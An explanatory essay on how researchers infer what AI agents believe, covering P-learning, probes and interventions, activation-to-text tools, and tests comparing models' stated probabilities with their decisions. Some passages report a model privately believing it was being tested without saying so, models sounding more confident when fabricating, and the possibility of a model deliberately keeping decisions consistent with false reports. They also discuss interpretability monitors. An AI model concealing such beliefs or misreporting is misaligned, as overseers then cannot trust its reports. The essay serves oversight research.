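Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit world model. They learn Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. A policy shows only which action the agent rates highest, while Q-values also show how much higher it rates that action than the others, including actions it never takes.

Even Q-values may not show where the agent expects an action to lead. In a maze with no randomness and a reward only for reaching the exit, the best possible value of a square is γ^*d*, where γ is the discount factor and *d* is the number of steps to the exit. With γ = 0.9, every square six steps away has a value of 0.53. Two models of the maze may differ on which of these squares an action leads to and still give that action the same Q-value. Researchers call such models value equivalent.

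Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that more goals can remove this ambiguity. For example, if the exit moves, two squares that were equally far from it will often be at different distances. Their method, P-learning, takes an agent's Q-values, policies and rewards for several goals and searches for the transition probabilities that make them consistent.

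It relies on the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the states it may lead to. Write *M*(*s′*, *g*) for the worth of arriving in state *s′* when the goal is *g*. This is the reward for arriving plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The Q-value of an action is the average of these worths, weighted by the chance of each next state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) × *M*(*s′*, *g*), summed over all the next states.

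Each goal gives one such equation, in which only the probabilities are unknown. The equations form a linear system, *MP* = *Q*, where the matrix *M* has a row for each goal and a column for each state. When the Q-values are exact, the system has a unique solution if *M* has full rank, which here means that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose an open passage next to the warehouse robot's sticky door also leads from the corridor to the room. Under one goal, the robot receives 1 unit of reward for every step that ends in the room. Under another, it receives 1 unit for every step that ends in the corridor. The robot can always reach either place in one step, so with γ = 0.5, the most it can expect from anywhere is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Arriving in the place its goal rewards is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and arriving in the other place is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

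The robot's Q-values for pushing the door are 1.3 when the goal is the room and 1.7 when the goal is the corridor. Write *p* for the chance that a push gets it into the room and *q* for the chance that it stays in the corridor. Then

2*p* + *q* = 1.3

*p* + 2*q* = 1.7

and the only solution is *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7.

The robot's policy for these goals would not have revealed this probability. The robot takes the passage to get to the room and stands still to stay in the corridor, so it never pushes the door, however likely it thinks a push is to work. Richens and colleagues needed goals with many steps to recover such a probability from a policy.

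Suppose that a failed push could also leave the robot in a loading bay, one step from both the room and the corridor. When the goal is the room, the bay and the corridor are each worth 1. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a Q-value of 1.3 still implies that *p* is 0.3. It doesn't show how the other 70% divides between the bay and the corridor, because they are worth the same, like the squares at equal distances from the exit. The Q-value with the corridor as the goal does show this, because the corridor is then worth 2 and the bay still 1.

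Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals an observer needs in a finite environment:

- If actions can have random results, as many goals as there are states are enough, for almost all reward functions.
- If each action has at most *N* possible results and the observer knows which they are, *N* − 1 goals are enough.
- If every action always has the same result, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The maze is an exception because many squares have exactly the same value, but adding a small random amount to the reward for each square would separate them.

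Two discount factors can be enough to identify a reward, but they don't generally identify the transition probabilities. Letcher and colleagues describe environments with four or more states where these probabilities remain ambiguous even if the observer has the Q-values for a single goal under every policy and every discount factor.

P-learning also needs known rewards, because a difference in desire can offset a difference in belief. If the room is the only goal, a Q-value of 1.3 also fits a robot that thinks its pushes work 60% of the time but dislikes pushing by 0.3 units. With the corridor as the goal, that robot would give pushing a Q-value of 1.1, not 1.7, so adding the second goal rules it out. This test assumes that the robot dislikes pushing equally under both goals. If it disliked pushing by 0.3 under the room goal and enjoyed it by 0.3 under the corridor goal, a belief of 60%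 would fit both Q-values.

If the Q-values are accurate, the solution matches the true environment. Otherwise, it is the model that best fits them, which Letcher and colleagues describe as a possible subjective belief of the agent. Some Q-values fit no model exactly. For example, if the robot's Q-values were 1.4 and 1.7, the equations would give chances of 37% and 67%, which add up to more than 100%.

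### What P-learning recovers in practice

Letcher and colleagues tested the method in *FourRooms*, a grid world with four connected rooms. One goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves had no randomness. Four were enough in a windy version, where a move could have only a few nearby results, and 20 in a version where the agent could be teleported.

They also used *Reacher*, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring its fingertip to four points, and received a reward only when it got there. The arm can be in infinitely many positions, so the theorems would require goals that cover the whole space. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. This may be because P-learning depends on how values change from one step to the next, which an agent can get right even if its values are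 wrong overall.

Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, and these did almost as well as the best possible policies in the real simulation. The new policies could bring the fingertip to a point twice as far away, put the joints at chosen angles and reach a chosen speed, although the original agent had trained only on fingertip positions. An observer who saw only the original agent's behaviour would have had little reason to think the agent contained information about how to do these things.

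Letcher and colleagues trained networks of different widths and depths on *Reacher* and found that agents that performed better also had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This result comes from one task, and a larger network might improve performance and model accuracy separately.

In *MountainCar*, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one agent trained on goals about position and another on goals about velocity. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents seem to share false beliefs, although the extraction method could also have introduced the same errors into both models.

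The method works only for agents that learn Q-values and can see the whole state, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large finite environments. It also recovers only an as-if belief, since the agent may store only Q-values.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can investigate what an agent represents by examining its activations, the numbers its neural network computes while processing an input. For example, they can record a robot's activations thousands of times, noting its location each time, and then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the location from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new recordings, the activations contain information about the robot's location.

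The robot may not use this information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest. Even if it detects the right property, later layers may not use it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that researchers usually have to supply the correct answers to train a probe, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief. For example, a probe trained on the robot's true location might find that location even when the robot acts as if it were somewhere else.

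Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing its activations and watching what it does. They can remove or strengthen the part that the probe reads, or replace some activations with those from another run (activation patching). If the robot relies on a representation of its location, giving it activations recorded in the loading bay should make it set off as if it were there.

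In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared probes with interventions in small language models that predict strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The right closing bracket depends on which of the brackets still open was opened last. Probes could also read how many brackets were open. On harder versions of the task, their estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, but removing this information from the activations didn't reduce the model's accuracy at all.

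The models instead relied on attention, which lets a network draw on earlier parts of its input. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by only 1.4 points. However, further interventions indicated that attention does use some of the depth information. A model may therefore use information even if removing that information has no effect.

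Studies of larger models have found similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with those that most affected whether a language model answered "True" or "False". Some features were in both groups, but many that the probe relied on had little influence on the answer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, pushing activations in the direction a probe had found didn't change the models' behaviour at any strength tested, while patching whole activations did.

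Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network's activity that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

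An intervention can also be hard to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found informative probes in two models. In one, changing the activations had the specific effect on spatial reasoning that the researchers were looking for. In the other, removing more of the activity did damage that wasn't specific to spatial reasoning, probably because the network used the same activity for many things.

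A probe that reads the robot's location finds a belief about the current state, but not about dynamics, such as what will happen if the robot pushes the door. To find that belief, researchers would have to find a representation of the expected result, check that it changes with the action the robot is considering, and show that altering it changes the robot's choice. Letcher and colleagues mention evidence from Bush and colleagues (2025) that some agents trained without a world model learn to predict the results of their actions internally. But that evidence doesn't include a full set of transition probabilities or show that only one set fits.

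Like behaviour, probes do not settle whether a model represents the temperatures of a room's air and walls or their average and difference. If linear probes can read one pair, other linear probes can read the other, so the researcher chooses between the pairs.

### Translating activity into text

A probe can only detect what researchers thought to look for in advance, but newer tools are less restricted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

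Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, before its release. In some tests the descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated, although it hadn't said so. This kind of belief is the hardest to identify from behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may give the same answer as one that doesn't. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

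Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact it needs to reach an answer but never writes down.

These tools matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, to research that can help with safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs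 monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Reports

An agent's answer to a question about its beliefs is also behaviour, and the agent may have reasons to say something other than what it believes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, and the same could be true of stated beliefs. Scoring rules can give people a reason to be accurate, but Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to offer a language model a credible reward, and that training may have taught it to state distorted probabilities.

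Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to be more confident when they were making things up. In random pairs of one correct answer and one fabrication, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. Mason and Anand suggest that training rewards fluent, confident text whether or not it is true. A measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word, which ordinary users don't see, ranked 76% of such pairs correctly.

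They also prove that a supervisor who sees only text, and lacks the resources to check it, can't train a model to be honest in every case. Suppose someone asks what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. A confident summary could be accurate if the study exists, but would be invented if it doesn't. The supervisor would see the same text either way, so they would have to reward both equally.

These results concern whether reports are accurate, not whether they are sincere. Someone who is sincerely wrong will also report high confidence in a false answer. To test sincerity, researchers compare what models say with what they choose. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and reported that confidence and actions don't match. But a mismatch could have causes other than insincerity. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and refuses a bet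 on it at 2 to 1 may be misreporting its belief, or it may be risk-averse.

### Testing reports without knowing the utility

Yamin and colleagues devised a way to test a model's reports without making assumptions about its risk aversion or how it weighs different kinds of mistake. If a reported probability contains all the model's information about an outcome, the model's decision shouldn't add to that information.

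Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model must have used information that it left out of its reports. A strong dislike of missing a diagnosis can't explain this, because it would apply equally to all 100. (The test assumes that the model's utility depends only on its decision and whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on other details about the patient, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with any report.)

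Yamin and colleagues also test whether a model's decisions move in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. They prove that if reports and decisions pass both tests, some nearly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and make the same decisions.

They applied the tests to models from 2025 on four diagnostic tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the reports did not. For GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek R1, adding the decision reduced the average error in predicting the illness by about 5%, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. Decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, and the evidence was weaker in the other six.

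Passing both tests wouldn't show that the reports are true. A model that halved every probability before stating it would pass, because the halved numbers contain the same information and rise and fall with the real ones. If this model diagnosed a disease whenever its real probability was above 40%, it would appear to use a threshold of 20%. An observer who believed its reports would conclude that it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is 1.5 times.

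This complicates attempts to infer what models value. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the penalties that models report assigning to different errors with the penalties that best explain their decisions, given their reported beliefs. A model that reports its beliefs on a distorted scale can seem to misreport its values.

### One belief behind many answers

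Giving a model known goals can reveal that it states probabilities on a distorted scale. If someone tells the model that halves its probabilities to act whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, and it applies this rule to its real belief, it will act whenever its stated probability is above 10%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave instructions like this to nine models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have kidney disease, 500 situations in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and 500 social science experiments whose results it had to predict. Three of the questions asked for probabilities and 13 asked for decisions.

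For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the model's answers to infer a single number, which they interpret as its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest of the answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

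The instructions framed the same decision in three ways, telling a model to act above a 33% chance, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at 2 to 1. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet, which could reflect risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, came closest to acting at the thresholds in its instructions, so its stated probabilities seem to be on roughly the right scale.

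Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that language models have beliefs. A realist, for example, would want to know what inside the model produces the pattern. The results also can't rule out that a model is deliberately keeping its decisions consistent with false reports.

The belief may belong to a particular piece of reasoning rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues asked for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another, so the reported belief may differ from the one behind the decision. Some of the information missing from the reports could have come from reasoning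 that took place only in the conversation about the decision.
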